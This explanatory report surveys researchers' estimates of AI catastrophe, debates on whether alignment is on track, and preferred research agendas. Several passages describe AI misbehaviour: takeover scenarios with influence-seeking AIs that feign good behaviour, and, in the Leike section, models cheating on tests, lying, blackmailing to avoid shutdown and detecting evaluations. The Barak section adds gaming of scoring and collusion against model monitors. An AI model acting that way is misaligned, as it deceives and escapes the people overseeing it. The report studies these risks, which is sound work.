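Respondents also disagreed about which futures count as a drastic loss. A future could be far better than the present and still fall far short of what was possible. The respondent who answered 20% meant it as a compromise between counting such a future and counting only the destruction of the world, and would have given a lower number for destruction alone.

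The word "intended" was also ambiguous. One person answered 56% on the misalignment question, assuming that it meant AI systems doing things that are bad for the future. Taken literally, the question also covers AI systems that disobey people with bad intentions, which could make the future better. This person's answer to the literal question would have been about 38%.

Two of the five largest gaps arose partly because respondents read the misalignment question broadly. One, who answered 15% and 50%, counted a future in which human preferences are so incoherent that any AI could only make people want something arbitrary and then provide it. Another, who answered 10% and 50%, included futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI, which few researchers would call a failure of alignment. The ten-point difference between the survey's means is therefore weak evidence about whether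 the field worries more about finding a solution or about getting people to use it.

### If AI causes a catastrophe, what kind will it be?

Bensinger's questions left the course of events open. Clarke and colleagues had asked about it nine months earlier, in the survey behind *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*. Supposing a catastrophe, respondents weighed five scenarios and an "other" option. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* explains the scenarios in plain terms:

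- **Rapid takeover by one system.** A single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable enough to dominate the world. Clarke and colleagues labeled this scenario "Superintelligence", after Bostrom's book, and later thought the label a mistake because the book describes many scenarios.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that want influence. They behave well for as long as good behavior keeps them in service, then turn on people once they are capable enough or some shock weakens human control.
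- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue what people can measure instead of what people care about. A police robot with orders to reduce the crime rate, for example, might make crimes harder to report. As such systems run more of society, people lose influence over the future.
- **War.** Developments in AI cause or worsen a war between humans, perhaps by undermining nuclear deterrence.
- **Misuse.** People deliberately use AI to cause the catastrophe, for instance by designing a biological weapon or making a dictatorship permanent.

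Researchers disagreed strongly about how likely the five scenarios were, but the medians don't show this. All five medians were between 10% and 12.5%, and "other" had a median of 20%.

Suppose, for example, that three researchers estimate the probabilities of war, misuse and takeover. Each puts 70% on a different scenario and 15% on each of the other two. The median for every scenario is then 15%, although every researcher thinks one scenario is much more likely than the others.

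The real answers partly fit this pattern. Most respondents considered several of the scenarios unlikely, but they disagreed about which ones. Of the respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three scenarios a probability that low. Yet for every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more.

Clarke and colleagues measured the disagreement with the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance between individual answers and the mean answer. They compared it with an extreme case in which respondents split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different option. In that case, every option has a mean of 100% ÷ 6, or about 16.7%. One sixth of the respondents answer 100%, which is 83.3 points from the mean, and the other five sixths answer 0%, which is 16.7 points from it:

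mean absolute deviation = (1/6 × 83.3) + (5/6 × 16.7) ≈ 28 points

If everyone gave the same answer, the deviation would be zero. The observed deviations were between 9 and 18 points, roughly one third to two thirds of the value for complete polarization. The deviation for the scenario with a single hostile AI was 13 points, a little under half of that value.

Respondents also had little confidence in their own estimates. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale where 0 meant "completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly" and 6 meant as certain as people are about a fair die. If a researcher's answer could easily have been 10 points higher on another day, some of the disagreement comes from unsteady guesses rather than settled differences of opinion. Clarke and colleagues would have needed to ask the same people twice to measure how much. Unsteady guesses are less likely to explain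 why one person gives a scenario 70% and another gives it 5%.

Readers can easily make too much of the high median for "other", because a catch-all option collects many different possibilities. Still, most of the additional scenarios respondents described had no public write-up at the time. The scenario with a single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than any other, but respondents gave it no more weight, and 69% of them said their estimate of it had fallen since they joined the field.

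The median respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take or gain control. Some of the "other" answers may also have involved misalignment, so the total could be higher. But many of these researchers thought that much of the danger would remain even if somebody solved alignment, because people could still fight wars with AI or misuse it.

The question's scope was also loose. Clarke and colleagues counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that an aligned AGI would have prevented, had anyone built one in time. Clarke and colleagues had meant to include such cases but agreed that their instructions did not make this clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure. The "war" figure may therefore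 include the danger of lacking powerful AI as well as the danger of having it.

### A threefold difference in nine months

Clarke and colleagues also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was about 10% and the mean 23%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. For a catastrophe within 50 years, the median was about 5%. It rose to about 25% when respondents imagined that the communities most concerned about long-term AI risk did no further work on it.

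The median for this overall estimate was 10%, much lower than the 30% median for Bensinger's misalignment question, even though the overall estimate covers war and deliberate misuse as well as misaligned AI. Differences between the two surveys are a more likely explanation than a change of opinion between August 2020 and May 2021.

The two surveys collected answers differently. Clarke and colleagues had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and two above 90%. Bensinger let people type any number, and thought that such a list makes low answers look normal. The phrase "existential catastrophe" may also sound more extreme than a future worth "drastically less than it could have been", though the two phrases had roughly the same meaning in the surveys.

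The two surveys also reached different people. MIRI's staff, who tend to give high estimates, were a larger share of Bensinger's respondents. That doesn't explain all of the difference, since the median answer to the misalignment question was still 26% among people who named another employer. Nobody has measured how much each of these explanations contributed.

### The 2026 summit estimates

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The most common answers were in the twenties, but nine people (15%) put the probability at 70% or higher.

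These estimates are well above the 5% median that AI authors gave in 2023 for a similar question with no deadline.

Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). Differences in expected timing account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

Some of the variation probably arises because attendees understood "disempowerment" differently. One would not use the word if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on the future, even with today's humans gone. Another excluded futures in which people deliberately hand power to successors, including AIs, that keep many human values. A third used the term more broadly. This person put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. A fourth found the term hard to define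 because most people already have limited control over their lives.

The median of 25% therefore combines catastrophes with outcomes that some respondents would accept. The question did not mention AI, so the median also covers other causes. One attendee, who thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, put most of their probability on indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Most attendees probably had AI in mind, given the subject of the meeting, but the survey cannot separate their AI estimates from the rest.

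### Why these numbers do not form a trend

The surveys asked about different things, so their medians of 10% in 2020, 30% in 2021 and 25% in 2026 don't show that concern rose and then eased as the field matured.

| Survey | Outcome | Cause | Deadline | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 scenario survey, overall estimate | Existential catastrophe | Human choices about AI | None | About 10% | 23% | 0.1–100% |
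| 2021 shortfall question | Future worth drastically less | Too little technical safety research | None | 20% | About 30% | 1.9–98% |
| 2021 misalignment question | Future worth drastically less | AI not doing what its deployers intended | None | 30% | About 40% | 2–98% |
| 2026 summit survey | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment | Any | 2100 | 25% | 34% | 5–95% |

Some of the differences would lower the 2026 estimate and others would raise it. A deadline lowers it, because a disaster in 2150 no longer counts. In the 2020 survey, a 50-year limit halved the median. Allowing any cause raises the estimate, and the change of outcome could work either way. A peaceful but mediocre future with people in charge could count as a drastic loss under the 2021 wording but would not count under the 2026 wording. A good future with AI systems in charge might count in 2026 but not in 2021. The combined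 effect is unknown, so although the estimate has fallen five points since 2021, concern may have risen a lot or fallen by more than that.

The respondents changed too, from people researching long-term AI topics to leaders in work on existential risk generally.

The small sample alone would make a five-point change hard to detect. Even if Bensinger's respondents had been a random sample of the field, the 95% confidence interval for the median misalignment answer would run from about 20% to 50%, which includes 25%.

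To measure a trend, organizers would have to ask the same question in different years, either of the same people or at least of people chosen in the same way. None of these surveys repeated an earlier survey's question.

### What named researchers said in autumn 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% in September 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. He gave the estimate after an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger from AI. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* added that he considered the risk from existing models "low". He was concerned about future systems that might improve themselves beyond human control.

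At a summit in October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). He also said that the result depends on what people do next. His estimate is higher than Hubinger's for the same outcome and period, but the two are compatible because Hubinger gave only a lower bound.

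Paul Christiano estimated the risk of a different outcome, an AI takeover, over a much shorter period. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and wrote the essay from which Clarke and colleagues took their scenarios about influence-seeking AIs and easy-to-measure goals. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, asked him how likely a takeover was in the next 6 to 12 months. He said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slow them down. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

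In a lecture a week earlier, Christiano had called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) records that he defined a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and running things on Earth, as humans do today. A president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during or soon after such a takeover, which is a weaker claim than predicting human extinction.

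Christiano also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Dividing his 10% estimate by one third does not give the chance that superintelligence would take over, because the 10% also covers cases in which developers slow down.

These estimates are hard to compare with the surveys because their deadlines differ. The summit's median risk of 25% comes to about 0.4% a year if spread evenly over the years to 2100. Spread the same way, Hubinger's figure is at least 1% a year and Turner's is about 4%. Christiano's 10% for a single year is roughly 25 times the summit's rate. An even spread is unrealistic, because most researchers expect the danger to be concentrated around the time very powerful AI arrives. Someone who expects it in 2033 could answer 25% for the century and close to zero for next year. Even so, Christiano's estimate suggests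 there is much less time to act than the summit's median does.

The estimates may not be higher than the summit's for the century as a whole. Anyone who sees a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 must see at least a 10% chance by 2100, so Hubinger could have answered the summit's question with a number below the median or far above it. Hubinger and Christiano commented on the draft wording of Bensinger's questions in 2021. The published data do not name respondents, so readers cannot tell whether either of them answered, or how his view has changed.

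Public estimates like these may be too high, because they come from people who chose to speak, and journalists have more reason to report a one-in-three chance of extinction than a one-in-a-thousand chance. However, some insiders may understate their concern in public. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press and express more fear in private, though this is one former employee's account and Coxon was trying to raise the alarm.

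Even a sincere estimate of 10% can mean different things. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggested that people inside an AI laboratory can use the number as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance of a plane crash.

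## Do they think the field is on track to solve alignment?

The alignment researchers who answered AE Studio's survey in spring 2024 mostly did not think the field was on track to solve alignment. AE Studio asked how far they agreed that current research is "on track" to solve the problem before AGI arrives, and the most common of the five possible responses was "somewhat disagree". Respondents also doubted that the field's existing agendas cover the plausible approaches to alignment well.

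Someone can doubt that the field is on track without wanting new agendas, because they may instead blame a shortage of researchers or time. The doubts about coverage suggest that many respondents thought the field was overlooking something, though they don't show what. The two results are a reason to search more widely, but they are little evidence about whether any particular neglected approach, including AE Studio's own, will work.

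In written comments, respondents described a small, insular field that lacks an agreed strategy and listens too much to a few thought leaders. They also worried that it has no objective measures of research impact. Without such measures, a respondent who ticks "somewhat disagree" is partly guessing how much work remains. Some wanted help from other disciplines, including cognitive psychology, neuroscience, game theory, law and philosophy. More than 55% of the sample agreed that alignment should be more multidisciplinary.

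### The "fewer than one in ten" claim

AE Studio's descriptions of the on-track result have become stronger over time. In early May 2024, Berg and colleagues wrote that alignment researchers "generally do not believe" current research is on track. At the end of that month, in *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, the company wrote that most of the researchers it sampled thought the field was not on track. It added that humanity "may well be on track to lose control of our future", but this is the company's own inference, as the survey statement did not cover loss of control.

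AE Studio later wrote on its website that fewer than one in ten of the "top alignment researchers" it had surveyed believed today's methods would solve the core problem before AGI. AE Studio now makes the same claim on its site about alignment researchers in general, in the present tense and without mentioning a survey or date.

Neither web page gives the count behind the claim. With about 125 respondents, the claim requires that 12 or fewer agreed with the statement. That is compatible with what AE Studio reported in 2024 but doesn't follow from it. Suppose 25 people had strongly disagreed, 45 had somewhat disagreed, 35 had chosen the middle option and 20 had agreed. "Somewhat disagree" would still be the most common answer and most people would have disagreed, but 16% would have agreed.

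Even if the count is right, the website's wording changes what respondents were judging. Current research includes whatever today's projects may discover, while "today's methods" suggests techniques already in use. The current site gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A researcher could have no faith in RLHF and still expect interpretability research to succeed. "Top" is also too strong a word for people who answered an open call and were mostly under 30. The answers date from 2024, so they can't show what researchers believe now.

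### Solving alignment and making progress on it

AE Studio called the same respondents hopeful about making significant progress on alignment before AGI, then qualified this to "at the very least" not pessimistic.

A researcher can expect significant progress and still consistently deny that the field is on track to solve alignment, because "solve" is a much higher bar than "make significant progress". Suppose a researcher expects new methods to cut the chance of a catastrophic failure from 40% to 15% by the time AGI arrives. Most people would call that significant progress, but hardly anyone would call the problem solved while a 15% chance of catastrophe remained.

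The two statements may also cover different research. The on-track statement was about current research, while the progress statement, as AE Studio describes it, wasn't limited to current research. Someone who expects a better agenda to appear in a few years could reasonably be pessimistic about current research but optimistic about progress overall.

"Solve" could mean finding a method that works at any level of capability, or one that is good enough for the first AGI systems. "Significant progress" could mean methods that make AI much safer, or only a clearer idea of why the problem is hard, which even a very pessimistic respondent might expect. We can therefore infer very little from the progress result about how much risk respondents thought would remain.

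Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so presumably many of them thought the field had until at least 2029 to solve alignment. A very short deadline therefore doesn't explain their doubts about whether the field is on track.

Neither statement measures difficulty directly, but the 2023 survey of AI authors included a question on how hard alignment is compared with other problems in AI. 57% of respondents thought it was harder, including 21% who answered "much harder". Yet most respondents did not think alignment was more valuable to work on now than other problems.

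Those two answers can be consistent. A year of work on a very hard problem may produce less progress, and some AI authors may think useful work has to wait until systems are closer to the ones that would be dangerous. Others may consider alignment less important. Asking alignment researchers about the value of the work would be less informative, since their choice of job already shows that nearly all of them think it is valuable.

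### Misjudging their colleagues

AE Studio's survey included statements of the form "I think X" and, later, matching statements of the form "I think the alignment community as a whole believes X". Berg and colleagues compared the two sets of answers to see how well respondents knew what their field believed.

Respondents were good at predicting how colleagues would rate research agendas. They did worse on several other subjects.

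| Subject | What respondents believed | What they thought the community believed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI within five years | Most did not expect it | That it is likely |
| Whether capabilities and alignment work conflict | Most thought they are compatible | That they are fundamentally incompatible |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Hopeful, or at least not pessimistic | Not especially hopeful |
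| Making alignment more multidisciplinary | More than 55% in favor | Lukewarm |

AE Studio compared these errors to the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. But on timelines and capabilities, respondents underestimated how many others shared their views. Most held one view and thought the community held the opposite one. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can last a long time if people keep quiet about opinions they wrongly think are unpopular.

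The method can also produce gaps between guesses and actual views when nobody is mistaken. If 70 out of 100 researchers disagree with a statement and all 100 know this, each would correctly answer that the community as a whole disagrees. The guesses would then show 100% disagreement against a true figure of 70%. A difference in degree between the two sets of answers is therefore weak evidence of error. Guesses that lean to the opposite side, as those on AGI timelines and capabilities did, are much stronger evidence. The results on optimism and on other disciplines are harder to interpret because respondents mostly imagined a lukewarm community. AE Studio suggested that a future version could let people predict the whole distribution of answers, which would avoid the problem.

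It is also unclear whom respondents had in mind. They were guessing about the whole field, but AE Studio could compare their guesses only with the answers of people who took the survey. If many well-known researchers expected AGI within five years but few of them took the survey, the guesses might have been right about the field and still looked wrong.

The 2026 summit survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave 2033 as the year by which AGI is 50% likely, and only 22% put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% or more. The survey asked different people a different question almost two years after AE Studio's survey, but its respondents also mostly did not expect AGI within five years. This makes it more plausible that AE Studio's respondents had misjudged their field.

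Such errors can affect what people work on. A researcher who wrongly believes that colleagues disapprove of any project that might make AI more capable could drop a useful one or hesitate to discuss it. AE Studio proposed measuring these misperceptions regularly, as forecasters check their predictions against results.

### Safety work that also makes AI more capable

Two of the paired statements dealt with capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful. According to AE Studio's later essay *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 70% of respondents disagreed with the statement "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed with "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals".

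Both statements are extreme, so they are easy to reject. Almost any useful alignment work has some probability of advancing capabilities, and a rule against all such work would leave researchers with little to do. A respondent could reject that rule and still want strict limits on publishing results that help developers build more powerful systems. Two people also told AE Studio that these questions were worded unclearly.

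AE Studio interpreted the answers to mean that researchers think capabilities are advancing so fast that alignment work would hardly speed them up. The survey did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess. Another possibility is that they think alignment and capabilities work often overlap. RLHF is the usual example, since it made language models both less likely to produce harmful answers and much more useful.

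The essay builds on that overlap. An alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. AE Studio argued that some methods may have a negative tax, making a system both safer and more capable, so that even a company with no interest in safety would adopt them. One reader replied that even if alignment research made AI more useful on average, the easiest safe AI could still be harder to build than the easiest dangerous one, and AE Studio agreed. Such methods would spread more easily, but nobody knows whether they would work on the most dangerous systems.

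### A majority for slowing down

More than 60% of AE Studio's respondents agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". This fits their doubts that the field is on track, because slower development would give alignment research more time.

Support for a general slowdown is also compatible with their tolerance for alignment work that might advance capabilities. Someone can favor a slowdown that affects everyone and still see little point in safety researchers alone giving up such work, because if a few hundred of them did, the rest of the industry would carry on at nearly the same pace.

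About 55% of respondents who had published an alignment paper supported slowing down, compared with about 75% of those who had not. Overall support would have been lower in a sample with a larger share of published researchers.

The statement also combined two policies without giving details, so people could agree with it whether they wanted a global ban on training larger models or wanted companies to wait a few months longer between releases. It did not specify who would enforce a slowdown, which could matter to this group. AE Studio trained a simple statistical model to predict answers to this item from personality and moral values, and the most useful single predictor was how much a person valued individual liberty. AE Studio suggested asking researchers next time how they would react to a government-enforced pause.

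### What has changed by 2026?

Neither the 2025 priorities survey nor the 2026 summit survey repeated AE Studio's on-track statement. CaML came closer in 2026 by asking whether work on preventing suffering on an enormous scale was both progressing well and on track. But that question wasn't about whether researchers will solve alignment before AGI. It also combined two claims, since progress can be good and still too slow.

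More recent evidence comes from memos that individual researchers wrote for fellow attendees before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. The organizers listed how well alignment is going among the main disagreements. Some attendees thought alignment could be solvable and that developers had largely dealt with worrying behavior in models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Others thought existing models were meaningfully misaligned, and that the same flaws in more capable models would threaten humanity's survival.

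Respondents to the summit survey gave an average of −0.14, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), when asked whether the community should put more resources into the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more resources, and the negative average came from those who expected it later. One critic of the survey pointed out that respondents could read the question in two ways. Some may have wanted to expand everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget, in which case spending more on one danger means spending less on another. Someone who assumed a fixed budget could answer "less" and still think alignment was going badly, so the result isn't clear evidence of optimism.

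#### Jan Leike's case for optimism

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem increasingly looks solvable. He had been nervous early in 2025 because developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models cheated on programming tests, lied, and in experiments blackmailed people to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo about the danger, but now thinks the memo "didn't age well".

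He changed his mind mainly because of automated auditing. Researchers give an auditing model a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown, and it tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A separate model then judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time. Fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehavior, which includes the blackmail, to almost zero.

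Models might score well only because they detect that they are being tested. Leike's team investigated this and removed a dataset that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to detect tests. The finished model detected them less often and misbehaved less, so he concluded that test detection explained only a small part of the improvement. He did not vouch for other companies' models, and he called auditing very imperfect even though it was the best measure available.

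Leike did not think any of this solved the hardest part of the problem. He wrote that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. His team made little progress in 2025 on supervising hard tasks with no clear right answer, despite focusing on them for much of the year.

His optimism is based on a plan for researchers to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. Since the model would be roughly human-level, they could still check its work. It could then work out how to align its successors, so the researchers wouldn't have to align superintelligence directly. Anthropic's Claude was already writing almost all of the team's research code.

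One reader objected that checking would be harder than Leike suggested. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, but many copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Judgment calls also come up throughout a project, such as what to plot or which odd result to mention, so reviewers can't check them separately from the rest of the work.

#### Boaz Barak's less hopeful view

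Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, agreed that more capable models had also become better aligned. But in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he argued that alignment was not improving fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. Models were still dishonest at times, still exploited flaws in how they were scored, and were still vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

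A simple calculation shows how both trends can be true. Suppose the rate at which models seriously misbehave halves every year, while the number of important tasks they perform quadruples. Each model is twice as reliable as the last, but the number of serious failures doubles every year. (These figures are only an illustration. Barak's graphs are "fake" because he drew them from intuition, not data.)

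Barak also rejected the idea that AI is already aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He thought the field needs many rounds of experiments rather than a single clever idea, and that AI can help with those experiments but not replace them. He expected companies to keep giving AI more consequential work, including research on making AI more capable, so he thought it was too risky to wait for an automated solution.

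He did find it very encouraging that alignment had continued to improve even though models had become too capable for people to supervise reliably at scale. The improvement came partly because developers could use models to monitor other models. This monitoring works only if the models don't secretly pursue goals of their own or conspire with each other. He warned that if they began to, researchers would struggle even to measure alignment. He was most worried about society's lack of preparation, which he called perhaps the best argument for a pause. But he considered a pause infeasible and doubted that governments would use the time well.

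Leike and Barak therefore agree that alignment has improved and that nobody has solved it. They differ most on how long the improvement has to last. Leike believes a trustworthy automated researcher is close, in which case existing methods need to work only until it can take over the research. Barak thinks people will have to keep improving alignment through many more rounds of experiments, while the consequences of failure grow more serious. Both work on alignment at companies that sell AI models, and both were writing about models from early 2026 or before.

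#### How many chances will researchers get?

Some researchers are more optimistic than Leike. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left an AI safety job in December 2025 after concluding that current strategies will be enough. The following month David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

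Garriga-Alonso argues that researchers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He thinks no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone, because models are expensive to build, improve fairly slowly during training, and have so far advanced smoothly from one to the next. But Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears that too little time is left to learn by trial and error.

Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, told Transformer that the hardest case, overseeing systems much smarter than people, is still untested. Greenblatt expects many methods to start breaking down once systems reach that level. Researchers also can't learn from a failure unless they notice it, which gets harder once they can't follow what a system is doing.

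Greenblatt nevertheless said that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, although people had put less effort into them than he had hoped. He thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard the world tries to reduce it, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could lower it to about 7%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likewise considers safe AI possible but doesn't expect companies to build it without regulation. A researcher with this view could think alignment is solvable and still answer that the field is not on track to solve it.

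## Which research agendas do they favor?

The alignment researchers in AE Studio's 2024 survey doubted that their field was on track, but they rated evaluations and interpretability as its most promising research, followed by work on controlling how models behave. Getting AI to solve alignment came third, and theory came last. McLean's interviewees also named interpretability and evaluations more often than any other technical work. In 2026, leaders in work on existential risk were asked a different question, and most wanted extra resources to go to policy and advocacy.

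### How AE Studio ranked the agendas

AE Studio asked respondents to rate how promising each research direction on a list was, using a five-point scale. It scored each answer from −2 ("very unpromising") to +2 ("very promising") and added up the scores for each direction. With about 125 respondents, a direction's total could range from −250 to +250.

Two agendas can get the same total from very different answers. Suppose 100 people all call one agenda "somewhat promising", which gives it 100 points. If 75 of them call another agenda "very promising" and 25 call it "very unpromising", it also gets 100 points (150 minus 50). The repository *Alignment survey dashboard* contains the anonymized answers, so readers can check how divided opinion was on a given agenda.

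The categories came from *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a 2023 index of active research. The table lists them in order of respondents' ratings.

| Place | Category | What the work involves | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Understanding existing models | Finding out how a trained model behaves and what it computes | Evaluations, interpretability |
| 2 | Controlling the model | Finding ways to change a model's behavior predictably | Preventing deception, editing a model's internals, keeping its goals stable in new situations |
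| 3 | Making AI solve it | Using AI models to help people supervise and align AI | Scalable oversight, including OpenAI's Superalignment project |
| 4 | Theory | Working out what the problem is and what a solution would require | Provably safe designs, corrigibility (getting very capable systems to keep accepting correction) |

These boundaries are rough. The review's main author warned readers that they probably wouldn't like the categories, and found scalable oversight hard to separate from the more ambitious interpretability work. The second category covers both ordinary fine-tuning and attempts to catch models that deceive their developers, and a researcher could easily favor one and not the other.

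The review's 2025 edition has different categories. One of them, *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, includes both methods for training models to behave well and the use of existing models to align later ones. The 2023 edition put those in separate categories, which came second and third in AE Studio's survey. A survey based on the 2025 categories could therefore produce a different ranking even if researchers' views had not changed.

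Respondents also predicted the community's ranking well, and Berg and colleagues called their accuracy impressive. Some of that accuracy could come from the method. If all respondents assumed that their colleagues agreed with them, the predicted totals would match the real totals exactly, even if most respondents knew nothing about their colleagues' views. But the same people badly misjudged what colleagues thought about AGI timelines, so they were not simply projecting their own opinions and more likely knew which agendas were popular.

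### Is the ranking a local optimum?

AE Studio suspects that evaluations and interpretability are "something of a local optimum", meaning that they are better than similar approaches but worse than some very different one. The company thinks researchers like these two agendas because they offer tangible, measurable and prestigious progress in the short term, not because they are the best way to solve alignment. It concludes that neglected approaches deserve more support.

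Its main evidence is respondents' doubts about the field's progress and coverage. Ryan Kidd of the MATS training program added some support in a comment on AE Studio's results, saying that funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new paradigms.

Some neglected approaches do have very few researchers. In written answers, respondents mentioned research on brain-like AGI, meaning AI that works on principles similar to the human brain's. The 2023 review estimated that one person was working full-time on a related agenda, which studies how the brain produces social and moral instincts, compared with about 80 on ambitious mechanistic interpretability. This is strong evidence that the agenda is neglected, but it doesn't show whether other researchers have overlooked it or considered it and decided not to pursue it.

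The argument also depends on better agendas existing, and the survey provides no evidence that they do. Respondents may think that evaluations and interpretability are the best options available but still not good enough, because the problem is very hard. AE Studio did not ask respondents why they preferred these agendas, so the prestige explanation is a guess.

Quick, measurable progress is also a good reason to favor an agenda, especially in a field whose members complain that they can't measure the impact of research. The *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* quotes the writer Niplav, who compared interpretability to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people and that some donors use as a benchmark for other charities. Niplav's reasoning is that interpretability is reasonably tractable, would probably help in many scenarios, and can absorb many more researchers.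 Supporters of any other agenda would then have to show that it would do more good than extra interpretability work, not just that it is neglected.

AE Studio would benefit if more funders accepted its reading of the survey, because it now advertises jobs on "promising, but neglected" alignment problems and invites funders to get in touch. It originally planned to spend profits from its consulting business on brain-computer interfaces, hoping that people with greatly enhanced abilities would be better at solving problems such as alignment. It moved toward working on alignment directly as it came to expect advanced AI sooner.

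In 2024 AE Studio expected its own favored approaches to fall under theory, the least popular category. But a later entry in the review, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, describes the company's agenda as a search for overlooked empirical ideas, lists the general approach as engineering, and estimates that about 15 people work on it. If that description is right, we can learn little about AE Studio's agenda from the low ratings for theory.

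Neglected work can also be practical. The 2025 edition of the review lists two papers on improving a model's alignment during pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text, and 16 on doing so afterward. In June 2026, CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* asked readers whether robust alignment requires intervening during pretraining.

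#### Do people just favor their own work?

Another explanation for the ranking is that researchers favor the agendas they already work on. MATS reported that 52% of the presentations by its winter 2023–24 trainees featured interpretability. AE Studio ran its survey shortly afterwards, and many respondents were at a similar career stage. Someone who has just spent months learning interpretability methods knows that agenda's successes well and has a personal interest in its future.

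But people also choose agendas because they already think them promising. One way to test this would be to compare interpretability researchers' ratings of interpretability with everyone else's. If people in other specialisms also rate it near the top, loyalty to their own work can't be the reason.

The wider industry doesn't fit the explanation well. In 2023, the review estimated that about 1,000 people worked on RLHF and similar methods, far more than on interpretability, and its main author thought the big laboratories were relying heavily on scalable oversight. Those agendas belong to the second and third categories. However, AE Studio's open call may have reached few of the people doing this work, so the numbers are only weak evidence against the explanation.

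AE Studio also looked for links between temperament and opinions about research. People who more strongly preferred a smaller reward now to a larger one later were slightly keener on theory, with a correlation of 0.19. AE Studio suggested that they might feel less urgency about alignment and so have more patience for work without immediate uses. The correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in support for theory, and comparing many traits with many opinions will produce some correlations this strong by chance.

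#### MATS applicants had similar preferences

Kidd reported that applicants to the summer 2024 MATS program and researchers interested in mentoring them had priorities similar to those of AE Studio's respondents. Both groups preferred understanding existing models to controlling AI or getting AI to solve alignment, and ranked theory last. This makes it less likely that AE Studio's ranking was due only to who happened to answer its open call.

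The mentors' agreement is more informative than the applicants' because it shows that the preference was not limited to newcomers. Applicants also have to consider where they will find mentors and jobs, so a student who thinks theory is more important might still apply to do interpretability, which offered more of both.

Interest in interpretability also varied with gender. Among 719 MATS applicants who gave their gender, interest in mechanistic interpretability skewed most toward men, and interest in AI governance skewed most toward women. Men made up almost 90% of AE Studio's sample, so a more balanced sample might have rated interpretability somewhat lower.

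### Looking inside models or testing their behavior

McLean asked the 17 interviewees which research direction or other activity would reduce existential risk the most. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports that mechanistic interpretability, black-box evaluations and governance research excited them most. Six named mechanistic interpretability, though two others opposed it. Four named black-box evaluations, which test a model's behavior without examining its internals, and four named governance research or technical work that supports it.

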